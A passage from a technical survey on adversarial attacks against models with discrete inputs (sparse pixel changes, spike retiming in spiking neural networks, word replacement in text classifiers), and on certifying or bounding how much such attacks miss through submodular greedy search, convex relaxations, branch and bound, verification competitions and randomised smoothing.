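| None | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Separate limit on each pixel | 84.6% | 9.1% | 14.6% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Limit on the length of the change | 89.8% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| Limit on the total change | 80.7% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Few pixels, from an older attack | 77.5% | 9.9% | 21.6% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Few pixels, from Sparse-PGD | 84.5% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |

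The projected version was stronger on nine of the 14 models with some kind of robust training, and the unprojected version was stronger on the other five. When the attacker had to change whole rows or square patches, the projected version was stronger in all 18 comparisons on CIFAR10 and ImageNet-100, sometimes by a wide margin. With a single 5 × 5 patch, it reduced one model's accuracy to 26.7%, compared with 44.3% for the unprojected version.

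The last row of the table is the clearest evidence that these searches can miss the worst case. Each gradient attack failed on about 75% of images when allowed to change 20 pixels. Random search, with the same budget, succeeded on more than half of those images. The model had learned to resist Sparse-PGD in particular, and Zhong and Liu attribute the difference to gradients that had become a poor guide to successful changes. They argue that this is common with pixel budgets, because the projection often moves the update away from the gradient's direction.

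Random search needs many steps to do this well. With fewer than 1,000 steps, Sparse-PGD was much stronger on most models, so Zhong and Liu use it to generate attacks during training. Training with only the projected gradient gave a final accuracy of 41.5% under the combined attacks, and training with only the unprojected gradient gave 39.4%. Choosing between them at random for each batch of images raised this to 61.7%.

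Another experiment measured how much the continuous scores and the restarts contributed. It started from an attack that projects the changed image itself onto the 20-pixel limit, and it targeted a model trained to resist changes of limited total size.

| Version of the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Projects the changed image directly | 49.4% |
| Separates colours from a binary mask | 58.0% |
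| Adds continuous scores for the mask | 33.9% |
| Adds random restarts of the scores | 18.1% |

Separating the mask from the colours made the attack weaker at first. It improved when small updates were allowed to accumulate in the continuous scores. Restarts then almost halved the remaining accuracy, which means that many of the earlier failures were searches that had become stuck on images where a successful 20-pixel change existed.

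## Projected-in-the-loop optimisation, worked through on spike timing

Yu and colleagues call their straight-through search projected-in-the-loop (PIL) optimisation. The model always runs on the strictly projected input during this search. They developed the method for the spike-timing attack they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

### Spiking neural networks

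The attack targets spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief on-off signals instead of real numbers. Each unit has a potential that leaks away over time and changes when spikes arrive. In the usual model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the potential at time step t is

u[t] = τ × u[t − 1] + the weighted sum of the spikes that arrive at step t

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. (Most versions also add a constant.) If the potential reaches a threshold, the unit sends out a spike and its potential returns to zero.

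The timing of the spikes therefore matters even if their number stays the same. Suppose τ is 0.5, the threshold is 1, and each incoming spike adds 0.7. If two spikes arrive in consecutive steps, the potential rises to 0.7 and then to 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05, so the unit fires. If the second spike arrives one step later, the potential reaches only 0.175 + 0.7 = 0.875, and the unit does not fire.

Firing is a step function of the potential, so it has no useful slope, and researchers substitute a surrogate gradient, usually the slope of a smooth curve. A gradient attack on discrete spikes therefore needs substitute slopes both inside the model and at its input. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) found that the choice of surrogate strongly affects how often white-box attacks succeed. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran the same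 one-step attack on the same CIFAR10 network with different surrogates, and the success rate ranged from 27% to 80%.

### The permitted changes

Researchers store the spikes on a pixel's timelines, or lines, in one of two ways. On a binary grid, a time bin records whether any spike occurred in it. On an integer grid, it records how many did, and the attacker moves the whole count as one packet. (One passage in the paper describes splitting counts into single spikes, but the formal definition and the published algorithm move whole packets.)

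Every spike or packet must stay on its own line and within the recording, and no two may share a bin. The attacker also has a jitter budget (a limit on each shift), a total-shift budget or a tamper count.

The attack shifts spikes in time without adding or removing any, so a defence that only counts the spikes at each pixel cannot detect it. Yu and colleagues argue that small shifts also resemble the natural timing noise of event cameras, but this is hard to accept for the bins they use. The N-MNIST recordings of handwritten digits last 300 milliseconds (Büchel, Lenz and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision*). With ten bins, a shift of one bin is about 30 milliseconds, whereas event cameras record times to the microsecond.

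### One step of the search

Suppose a recording contains 1,000 spikes and the attacker may move 100 of them. One of its lines has four bins, with spike a in bin 1 and spike b in bin 2. Every spike has a score, or shift logit, for each bin it could occupy, including its current one. A softmax with temperature κ converts these scores into probabilities. Partway through the search, with κ = 1, they might be:

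| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of spike a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Scores of spike b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Probabilities of spike a | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Probabilities of spike b | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Soft line | 0.15 | 0.42 | 1.14 | 0.28 |

The soft line is the sum of the two rows of probabilities. It still totals two spikes, but they are spread over all four bins, and bin 3 holds more than one.

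The strict projection then considers the possible moves from most to least probable, breaking ties in favour of the shorter move. Here it moves a to bin 3, which blocks b from going there. b's next option is bin 4, with a probability of 0.20. If the other lines have used up the budget by then, b stays in bin 2, and the projected line has spikes in bins 2 and 3.

The model now runs on x_PIL, the straight-through combination of the projected and soft recordings, and the search tries to maximise

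J = L(f(x_PIL), y) − λ_cap × Cap − λ_budget × R

The first term is the model's loss on the projected input. The other two are penalties on the soft input:

- Cap measures overcrowding. It takes the expected number of spikes in each bin, squares any excess over 1, adds up the squares and divides by the number of spikes. The 0.14 excess in bin 3 contributes to it.
- R measures how far the soft input exceeds the budget. It equals S/ε − 1 if this is positive and 0 otherwise, where ε is the budget. For a tamper count, S is the expected number of spikes that move. For a total-shift budget, it is the expected sum of the shifts. A jitter budget needs no such penalty, because the scores cover only the permitted shifts.
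- λ_cap and λ_budget set the weights of the penalties. Yu and colleagues use 20 and 10.

If the soft recording moves 150 spikes in expectation, R is 150/100 − 1 = 0.5. The penalty then favours leaving spikes in their current bins, because each unit of probability placed on a spike's current bin raises J by λ_budget/ε = 10/100 = 0.1.

The step ends by updating the scores. Suppose the first row below gives the slope of the loss with respect to each of the four bins. The second row adds the penalties for spike a, which is currently in bin 1.

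| | Bin 1 (stay) | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Slope of J | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.094 | 0.03 |
| Change in score | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| New score of a | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

A score's gradient is positive under the softmax rule if the slope for its bin is above the spike's probability-weighted average slope. That average is 0.059 here, so the scores for bins 1 and 3 rise. Without the budget penalty, the score for staying would have fallen.

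The update uses only the gradient's sign:

φ ← clip(φ + α × sign(∇J))

All scores start at 0, and the step size α is 1. Clipping keeps every score between −10 and 10 so that the probabilities do not settle too early. The attack repeats the step 20 times for jitter budgets and 40 times for the others, then projects once more and returns the result.

### How each part should reduce the projection loss

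PIL measures the loss on the projected input at every step, so the search does not depend on improvements in a soft loss that the final conversion could undo. Its straight-through gradient can still point in the wrong direction. The two penalties keep the soft input close to an input the projection can reproduce.

The capacity penalty discourages several spikes from being moved to the same bin, where the projection can place only one. The budget penalty reduces a much larger mismatch, in the number of spikes moved. At the start, all ten bins are equally probable, so the soft input moves 90% of the spikes. For a gesture recording with about 163,000 spikes, that is about 147,000, even if the tamper count is only 4,000.

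The budget penalty probably also helps because the update ignores the size of the gradient. Without the penalty, a move that barely raises the loss can gain as much per step as one that raises it a lot, and the projection may choose the wrong one. While the penalty is active, a move gains relative to staying put only if its predicted benefit is larger by at least λ_budget/ε. For a total-shift budget, this threshold grows with the length of the move, which compensates for a weakness of the projection. The projection ranks moves by probability alone, so it could use up the budget on a few long moves.

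### Inputs that the projection cannot reach

The projection keeps making the most probable available moves until it has used the whole budget, even if that means moving spikes that are most likely to stay where they are. Yu and colleagues report that their attacks often moved fewer spikes than the budget allowed, but the published algorithm could stop early only if it ran out of free bins.

Going through the list only once also rules out some combinations. Suppose spikes in bins 1 and 2 should both move one bin later. If the move from bin 1 comes first in the list, the projection rejects it because bin 2 is still occupied. The projection then moves the spike in bin 2 to bin 3, which frees bin 2, but it never retries the first move.

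On integer grids, the projection cannot produce some feasible inputs, whatever the scores. If two neighbouring bins hold five spikes and one, exchanging them satisfies the formal constraints and changes the input. The projection cannot make this exchange because neither packet can move until the other has left. If every bin on a line holds a packet, none can move. Yu and colleagues exclude such exchanges to avoid wasting budget on moves that cancel out. That reasoning holds for binary grids, where exchanging two identical spikes changes nothing, but not for integer grids, where packets can differ in size.

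### Datasets and main results

Yu and colleagues tested the attack on N-MNIST (handwritten digits), DVS-Gesture (11 hand and arm gestures) and CIFAR10-DVS (event-camera versions of CIFAR10 images). They attacked only recordings that the model classified correctly, using 1,000 from N-MNIST, 100 from CIFAR10-DVS and all of those in the DVS-Gesture test set. The models were the transformer SpikingResformer and spiking versions of common image networks (ConvNet, ResNet18 and VGGSNN).

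On binary grids, a jitter of one bin was enough to fool every model on at least 92% of recordings. Integer grids were harder to attack. With a total-shift budget of 8,000 on DVS-Gesture, the attack fooled VGGSNN on 98.5% of binary recordings but only 55.0% of integer ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to counts changing the network's internal values more smoothly than on-off signals do. Part of the difference may also come from exchanges that the projection cannot make, so other retimings might fool the integer model more often.

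The same uncertainty affects a test with finer bins. When Yu and colleagues divided binary gesture recordings into 40 bins instead of ten, the success rate with a tamper count of 4,000 fell from 98.9% to 13.3%. Finer bins create more spikes, so the same budget covers a smaller share of them. The search also has four times as many options per spike with finer bins, so it may be worse at finding the best ones.

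### The ablation

Yu and colleagues ran an ablation for VGGSNN on DVS-Gesture, removing one part of the method at a time to see how much each contributes. The version without PIL searches with soft timings and projects only at the end. The table shows success rates, with each budget in brackets.

| Version | Binary, jitter (1) | Binary, total shift (8,000) | Binary, tamper count (4,000) | Integer, jitter (3) | Integer, total shift (16,000) | Integer, tamper count (8,000) |
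|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 96.4% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 85.0% | 79.1% | 95.9% |
| Without PIL | 92.7% | 84.3% | 88.6% | 63.0% | 61.5% | 83.1% |
| Without the capacity penalty | 95.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 77.6% | 77.2% | 89.6% |
| Without the budget penalty | – | 76.6% | 93.0% | – | 42.4% | 84.9% |

PIL helped under every budget. In the binary test with a total-shift budget, the version without PIL failed on 43 of 274 recordings, while the full attack failed on four. Successful retimings therefore existed for at least 39 of the recordings on which the soft search failed.

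The budget penalty mattered even more under total-shift budgets. Removing it almost halved the success rate on integer data, from 79.1% to 42.4%. The effect was smaller for tamper counts, where a long move uses no more of the budget than a short one.

On binary data, removing the capacity penalty changed nothing under the total-shift budget, and under the other budgets the attack succeeded on one or two fewer recordings. On integer data, removing it lowered the success rate by 2 to 7 percentage points. Yu and colleagues write in an appendix that removing either penalty makes the attack noticeably weaker, but for the capacity penalty this is true only on integer grids.

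### SpikeFool and PDSG-SDA

Yu and colleagues also compared their attack with two that add and remove spikes. SpikeFool, by Büchel and colleagues, uses DeepFool to estimate the nearest point on the decision boundary, then a linear solver to concentrate the change in a few bins. It rounds the result to whole numbers in every iteration, so it too avoids leaving the whole conversion to the end. Near the boundary, DeepFool's steps become so small that they may not make any unit fire. Büchel and colleagues therefore set a minimum step size, without which SpikeFool succeeded on only 12.9% of 100 N-MNIST recordings. With it, the success rate was above 99%, with a median of about 260 changed bins. Nearly all the changes added spikes.

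PDSG-SDA, by Lun and colleagues, combines a new surrogate gradient (PDSG) with a search over binary recordings (SDA). The surrogate is a bell curve whose width depends on how much the potentials in the attacked network vary. The search works as follows:

1. Use the gradient to select the bins where a flip should help most, starting with ten and adding ten more each round.
2. Flip each selected bin separately, run the model, and measure the actual change in the loss.
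3. Keep all the flips that helped, and repeat until the model makes a mistake.
4. Sort the flips by their measured effect and undo as many of the weakest as possible without losing the success.

The second step measures the effect of a whole flip, which the gradient cannot predict reliably. Because it tests flips one at a time, it can still misjudge their combined effect. Lun and colleagues say the initial selection leads to a local optimum, so they added the fourth step. On CIFAR10-DVS, measuring the flips and undoing the weakest raised the success rate from 72% to 78% and reduced the median number of changes from 450 to about 350. The new surrogate brought these figures to 82% and 303.

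They also tested an attack that Yao, Zhao and Gu designed for raw event data in *Exploring Vulnerabilities in Spiking Neural Networks*. This attack, which is based on Gumbel-softmax samples, needed a median of 8,741 changes on CIFAR10-DVS and succeeded on only 65% of recordings, although it is not specifically designed to make few changes.

The next table shows the success rates Yu and colleagues measured on binary grids. The budget is the number of spikes moved for retiming and the number of bins changed for the other two attacks.

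| Dataset and model | Budget | Retiming | SpikeFool | PDSG-SDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, ConvNet | 200 | 13.0% | 50.4% | 64.7% |
| N-MNIST, ConvNet | 400 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 97.4% |
| N-MNIST, ResNet18 | 200 | 78.9% | 12.5% | 62.1% |
| N-MNIST, ResNet18 | 400 | 100% | 69.7% | 98.8% |
| N-MNIST, VGGSNN | 200 | 18.3% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| N-MNIST, VGGSNN | 400 | 99.8% | 69.5% | 72.4% |
| DVS-Gesture, ResNet18 | 2,000 | 67.9% | 34.3% | 82.4% |
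| DVS-Gesture, ResNet18 | 4,000 | 98.5% | 72.9% | 91.2% |
| DVS-Gesture, VGGSNN | 2,000 | 87.2% | 18.9% | 67.1% |
| DVS-Gesture, VGGSNN | 4,000 | 98.9% | 25.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, ResNet18 | 2,000 | 42.0% | 83.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, ResNet18 | 4,000 | 80.0% | 93.0% | 100% |

Both competing attacks outperformed retiming on CIFAR10-DVS and, with the smaller budget, on the N-MNIST ConvNet. PDSG-SDA also outperformed it on the gesture ResNet18 at budgets below 4,000. Retiming did better in most of the other comparisons, and Yu and colleagues stress that it did so under a stricter constraint, since it cannot add or delete spikes.

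However, the budgets are not equivalent. Moving a spike empties one bin and fills another, so 2,000 moves can change 4,000 bins. If we compare 2,000 moves with 4,000 changed bins, and 200 with 400, PDSG-SDA has the higher success rate in five of the six cases. The exception is VGGSNN on DVS-Gesture, where retiming succeeded on 87.2% of recordings with 2,000 moves and PDSG-SDA on 85.0% with 4,000 changed bins. PDSG-SDA could have produced any of those retimed recordings within its budget, so it must have missed some successful inputs. SpikeFool, which succeeded on 25.5%, must have missed many more.

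SpikeFool's results also seem to depend on its setup. When Lun and colleagues tested it on DVS-Gesture with the same type of network, it eventually fooled the network on 69% of recordings, needing at most 1,908 changes for half of those. This suggests a success rate of about 35% with a budget of 2,000, compared with the 18.9% that Yu and colleagues report.

### Adversarial training with the soft version

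To save time during adversarial training, Yu and colleagues search with soft recordings and project only once, so they train the model on the version of the attack that did worse in the ablation. For a tamper count on a typical gesture recording, each strict projection has to sort about 1.5 million possible moves. They call this a modest overhead when discussing how much computation the attack needs but relatively slow when discussing training, and they give no timings.

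Training helped much more on integer grids. They trained VGGSNN on gesture recordings with a total-shift budget of 8,000 and then attacked it with the same budget:

| Grid | Accuracy without attack, ordinary training | Accuracy without attack, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 95.1% | 48.3% | 6.3% |
| Integer | 94.8% | 68.8% | 54.5% |

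On integer grids, this training also protected better against retiming than training on attacks that change the spike counts. Across nine retiming budgets, the attack succeeded on an average of 20% of the recordings that the model otherwise classified correctly, compared with 31% to 37% for models trained on the other attacks.

### Evidence that the attack misses successful inputs

Yu and colleagues say their attack is not guaranteed to be globally optimal because the problem is combinatorial and the network's loss is not concave. They note that SpikeFool and PDSG-SDA offer no such guarantee either. The paper does not prove that retiming is computationally hard, but its results confirm that the attack lacks this guarantee.

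On CIFAR10-DVS, the attack fooled ResNet18 on 51% of recordings with a total-shift budget of 2,000, but on only 42% with a tamper-count budget of 2,000. Every spike that moves shifts by at least one bin, so any retiming within the total-shift budget moves at most 2,000 spikes and also satisfies the tamper-count budget. If both tests used the same 100 recordings, as the description suggests, the attack under the tamper-count budget failed to find a successful retiming that existed for at least nine of them.

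The N-MNIST ConvNet is a more striking example. Attacking it directly with a tamper count of 300 succeeded on 53.1% of recordings. When Yu and colleagues used the average loss of six models as the objective, the success rate against the same ConvNet rose to 93.4%, and it was 93.6% when they also limited the jitter to three bins and the total shift to 750. The direct attack therefore failed to find successful retimings for roughly 40% of the recordings, even though it had only one model to fool and fewer constraints.

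Attacks with larger budgets also sometimes did worse. One adversarially trained model was 27.1% accurate under attacks with a jitter of one bin and 29.9% accurate with a jitter of three, although its true worst-case accuracy cannot rise when the attacker gains more options.

Yu and colleagues claim that PIL and the penalties narrow the gap between the relaxed problem and the projected one, and lead to strong local optima. The ablation supports only the weaker claim that these parts usually make the attack succeed more often. They do not report losses for the soft and projected inputs, so the ablation does not show how much of the improvement came from a smaller projection loss and how much from a better search. Comparing the two losses would take one extra run of the model per recording. The relaxation gap is harder to measure because it requires the best soft and the best discrete solution,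 and the paper has neither. They also do not test whether the final retimings are local optima, for example by checking whether any single further change would raise the loss.

For very small budgets, testing every retiming would find the true optimum. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) does this for a limited set of timing changes and records the model's output for each. An N-MNIST recording has about 2,800 spikes, which allow at most about 25,000 single moves. A computer testing 1,000 recordings per second could check these in 25 seconds, but all pairs of moves would take nearly four days and all triples more than 80 years. The smallest budget in the experiments is 200 moves.

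For larger budgets, a proven upper limit on the loss would show how much an attack could have missed. *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives two methods for calculating certified bounds for spiking networks, S-IBP and S-CROWN. Yu and colleagues do not calculate such a bound for retiming, so the gap between their attack and the worst case remains unknown.

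## Where guarantees return, and how to bound what an attack missed

If changes to an input never reinforce one another, a greedy search provably comes close to the worst case. For other models, a separate calculation can prove an upper limit on the loss. The attack can have missed at most the difference between that limit and the loss it achieved.

### Greedy search with diminishing returns

Let g(S) be the most that an attacker can raise the loss by changing only items in the set S. This function is monotone, meaning that a larger set never gives a lower value, because the attacker can always leave the extra items alone. It is submodular if changes also have diminishing returns. For any set S inside a larger set T, and any item i outside T, this means

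g(S + i) − g(S) ≥ g(T + i) − g(T)

A greedy attack starts with no changes and repeatedly adds the item that raises g most, until it has m items. Its guarantee follows in four steps:

1. Let g* be the value of the best set of m items, and let G be the greedy attack's set at some point in the search. Adding all m of the best items to G would bring its value to at least g*.
2. With diminishing returns, adding these items together raises g by no more than the sum of what each would add to G on its own. At least one of them must therefore raise g by (g* − g(G))/m or more.
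3. The greedy attack picks the item that helps most, so every step removes at least 1/m of the remaining shortfall.
4. After m steps, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ × g*, which is always less than g*/e.

The attack therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63%. The guarantee is higher for small budgets, at 75% for two changes and 65% for ten.

The second step also implies that, for a particular input, the optimum cannot exceed the greedy value plus the m largest gains still available from single items. If a greedy attack with two changes reaches 0.60, and the two best remaining items would add 0.05 and 0.03, the optimum is at most 0.68, so the attack has achieved at least 88% of it.

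All of this fails if changes reinforce one another. Suppose changes 1 and 2 do nothing alone but raise the loss by 1 together, while change 3 adds 0.1 unless both of the others are present. With two changes allowed, the greedy attack takes change 3 first. Adding either of the others then gains nothing, so the attack ends at 0.1, a tenth of the optimum. The limit for the particular input is also wrong, because the formula sees no further gain from any single change and so gives 0.1 as the best possible result.

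### Two text classifiers

Lei and colleagues prove diminishing returns for simplified versions of two common text classifiers. One is a convolutional network, in which filters respond to short windows of words. The network keeps each filter's highest response anywhere in the text and adds these up. The theorem assumes that:

- the windows do not overlap;
- the weights in the final sum are never negative;
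- no permitted replacement lowers any filter's response;
- a higher response before the activation function never gives a lower one after it;
- the network has no softmax and no dropout, which switches off units at random.

A new response then matters only if it exceeds the filter's current maximum, which earlier changes can only have raised. The assumption about replacements is especially hard to satisfy, because a new word often strengthens some filters' responses and weakens others.

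The proof also works only if each word has a single possible replacement, a condition missing from the theorem. Suppose the score counts active filters, and word 1 has two possible replacements. One activates filters a, b and c, and the other activates d and e. Word 2's replacement activates b and c, and word 3's activates a. If the attacker can change only word 1, the best score is 3, and allowing changes to word 3 as well does not raise it. If the attacker can change words 1 and 2, the best score is 4, and also allowing changes to word 3 raises it to 5. A 1978 theorem still guarantees the greedy attack at least half the optimal score here, if the attack chooses one replacement at a time and never revises it.

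The other classifier is a recurrent network, which reads the text word by word and carries information forward in a hidden state. The theorem assumes that this state is a single number, that the weights on it are positive, and that the activation function never falls or curves upwards. ReLU fails the last condition because it curves upwards at zero, and sigmoid and tanh meet it only for positive inputs.

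Neither theorem covers the classifiers in the experiments. The recurrent network had 512 hidden units, and the convolutional network used dropout even when making predictions. The table shows how often three word-replacement attacks fooled the convolutional network when they could change up to 20% of the words.

| Texts | Ranking by gradient | Greedy, one word at a time | Greedy, five words at a time |
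|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The attack in the last column uses gradients to select five words, then tests combinations of their replacements. It took about a quarter as long as changing one word at a time, the method the 63% guarantee applies to. Reaching 63% of the best score may not be enough to change the label, so the results are consistent with the guarantee. Lei and colleagues suggest that the random effects of dropout hid the benefit of single replacements. Words that reinforce one another would produce the same pattern, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

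Ranking by gradient was the weakest attack on all three datasets, even though it finds the exact optimum of a linear approximation to the loss. That guarantee is of little use because it doesn't extend to the loss itself.

### Upper limits from convex relaxations

For a ReLU network, a verifier can get a valid upper limit by replacing each ReLU with a set of linear conditions that its true output always satisfies. If the ReLU's input z lies between l (below zero) and u (above zero), its output y must satisfy

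y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of y against z, these conditions form a triangle that contains the ReLU's bent line. Letting the on-off variable in Tjeng and colleagues' exact description take any value from 0 to 1 gives the same conditions. They are all linear, so a computer can find the global maximum of the relaxed problem efficiently.

The ring of four inputs, on which PGD stopped at 2, shows how this helps. Each difference |xᵢ − xⱼ| is the sum of two ReLUs with inputs z = xᵢ − xⱼ and −z, both between −1 and 1. The triangles limit their outputs to at most (1 + z)/2 and (1 − z)/2, which add up to 1, so the total over four differences cannot exceed 4. The input (0, 1, 0, 1) reaches 4, so it is optimal.

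The limit is often higher than the true maximum. For a ring of three inputs, the same calculation gives 3. But among three values that are each 0 or 1, two must be equal, so the true maximum is 2.

Wang and colleagues call a verification method sound if it never certifies a vulnerable input as robust, and complete if it also certifies every robust input. A relaxation is sound but usually incomplete.

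Discrete inputs need a relaxation too. For text, one can take the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all permitted words and prove that the prediction stays the same throughout the box. For graphs, Bojchevski and Günnemann first add a node for each edge that the attacker can flip. This turns the choice among all subsets of a node's edges into separate yes-or-no choices, which they then relax to obtain their bound for a global budget.

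### Branch and bound

Branch and bound, the method behind Zhang and colleagues' attack, closes the gap by splitting the problem and discarding every part whose upper limit is no higher than the best attack already found. For the ring of three inputs, it can split on the inputs themselves:

| Inputs fixed so far | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| x₁ = 0 | 3 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 2 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 2 |

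The cases with x₁ = 1 are mirror images. Once two inputs are fixed, every ReLU is either always on or always off, so the triangles no longer add any error. The input (0, 1, 0) scores 2, which proves that 2 is the maximum.

When a solver stops early, the value of its best feasible input is a lower bound on the optimum, and the highest bound among the remaining parts of the search space is an upper bound. If the solver had found (0, 1, 0) but stopped after fixing x₁, it would have shown that the maximum lies between 2 and 3. A model that makes a mistake only when the objective exceeds 3 would then be provably robust, but the robustness of a model with a threshold of 2.5 would remain undecided.

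Mixed-integer programming solvers use this method on problems that combine linear conditions with variables restricted to whole numbers. Most discrete attacks are easy to write in this form:

- For binary pixels, sᵢ is 1 if the attacker flips pixel i. The altered pixel is xᵢ + (1 − 2xᵢ)sᵢ, and the budget is s₁ + … + sₙ ≤ B.
- For text, each permitted word at a position has its own on-off variable, and exactly one of them is 1. The embedding is the sum of the words' embeddings, each multiplied by its variable.
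- For graphs, a neighbour's message h counts only if the edge variable s is 1, which requires the product p = s × h. If h lies between l and u, two linear conditions give this product exactly: p lies between l × s and u × s, and h − p lies between l(1 − s) and u(1 − s).

Networks that average over neighbours need further conditions, because flipping an edge also changes the number of neighbours.

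### The scale of exact verification in 2026

Developers of verification tools compete each year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The tool combines relaxations with branch and bound on graphics processors. It also won the previous year's competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Its developers had just added a step that rules out regions within each part of the problem, which cut running time by more than half on one kind of control problem.

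The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
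| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Encoded logical formulas | 100–35,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

Katz and colleagues studied the collision-avoidance networks in 2017, when some problems took days and others never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 problems, taking at most about two minutes per problem. A network's size is a poor guide to difficulty. One tool settled every problem for a network with 138 million parameters, partly because some of these problems allowed changes to only a single pixel, but it left many undecided for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign networks.

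Most of the problems have continuous inputs, but those built from logical formulas have discrete ones. Each of their networks has an extra output that is positive unless every input is 0 or 1, and a valid counterexample must keep this output at or below zero. The largest formulas have 100 variables, or about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and four tools settled all 100 problems. This is consistent with NP-hardness, which concerns how the difficulty of the worst instances grows with size.

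The sentence-classifier problems use a box in place of a discrete set of rewordings. Their designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the embeddings of all the versions. The 418 proofs therefore cover every version. Each of the 662 counterexamples is only a point inside a box and may not be the embedding of any sentence, so the number of sentences with a harmful rewording could be much lower than 662.

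Software errors can also make proofs wrong. The competition recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, far more than any competitor. The designers had already removed most problems with known counterexamples, so mistakes there would probably have gone unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues hope that tools will eventually have to supply proofs that others can check.

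### Randomised smoothing for discrete inputs

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier that runs the original one on many random variations of an input and takes a majority vote. This avoids analysing the network's internal structure. In a version that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2020, each variation keeps a few randomly chosen parts of the input and blanks out the rest.

Suppose a text has 100 words and each variation keeps five. If the attacker changes r words, a variation looks exactly the same as before unless it contains at least one of them. The probability that it does is

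Δ = 1 − C(100 − r, 5)/C(100, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five words from n. The attacker can therefore lower the correct label's share of the votes by at most Δ. For five changed words, Δ is about 23%.

The true share has to be estimated from samples. If the correct label wins 7,700 of 10,000 votes, a standard statistical bound puts its true share at 75.1% or more, with 99.9% confidence. After any five changes the share is still at least 52.1%, so the label keeps its majority. After six, the lower bound falls to 48.1%, so a majority is no longer guaranteed. The certificate holds for any replacement words, so it covers any list of synonyms.

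Other versions change items at random instead of hiding them. *SAFER* replaces words with random synonyms, and similar methods for graphs randomly add or delete edges. Adding each missing edge with a probability of 1% would add about 45,000 edges to a citation network of 2,995 papers, so these methods usually add edges with a much lower probability than they delete them.

The certificate applies only to the majority vote, so it does not limit what an attack could do to the original classifier. A model that receives five words at a time may also be much less accurate.

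### Combining attacks and certificates

For the same model, input and feasible set, an attack and a certificate together give

attack value ≤ true optimum ≤ certified bound

If an attack reaches a loss of 1.8 and a certificate proves that no feasible input has a loss above 2.4, the attack has achieved at least 75% of the optimum. This holds even if the attack has no guarantee of its own.

The same reasoning gives a range for a model's accuracy. Consider a purely hypothetical test set of 100 inputs, all of which the model classifies correctly before any attack:

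| Result | Inputs |
|---|---|
| The attack succeeds | 35 |
| A certificate proves that no attack can succeed | 45 |
| Undecided | 20 |

The true robust accuracy is at least 45%, because 45 of the 100 inputs are certified safe, and at most 65%, because the attack succeeded on 35. Reporting only the attack results would give 65%, and only the certificates 45%. A stronger attack can lower the upper bound, and a tighter certificate can raise the lower one. If a new attack succeeded on 12 of the 20 undecided inputs and a better certificate covered five others, the range would narrow to between 50% and 53%.

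One can calculate such ranges for real networks from the figures Ladner and colleagues give. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network, and the undecided images are those on which it ran out of time.

| Images and limit per pixel | Network | Proved robust | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
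| CIFAR10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |

With the smaller limit, the solver failed on more images for the wide network, so its certified accuracy is almost six percentage points lower than the standard network's. But the wide network's range extends higher, so it may be the more robust of the two.

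### Checks without a certificate

For many discrete attacks, no useful certificate exists. Researchers can still look for evidence that an attack is missing better inputs.

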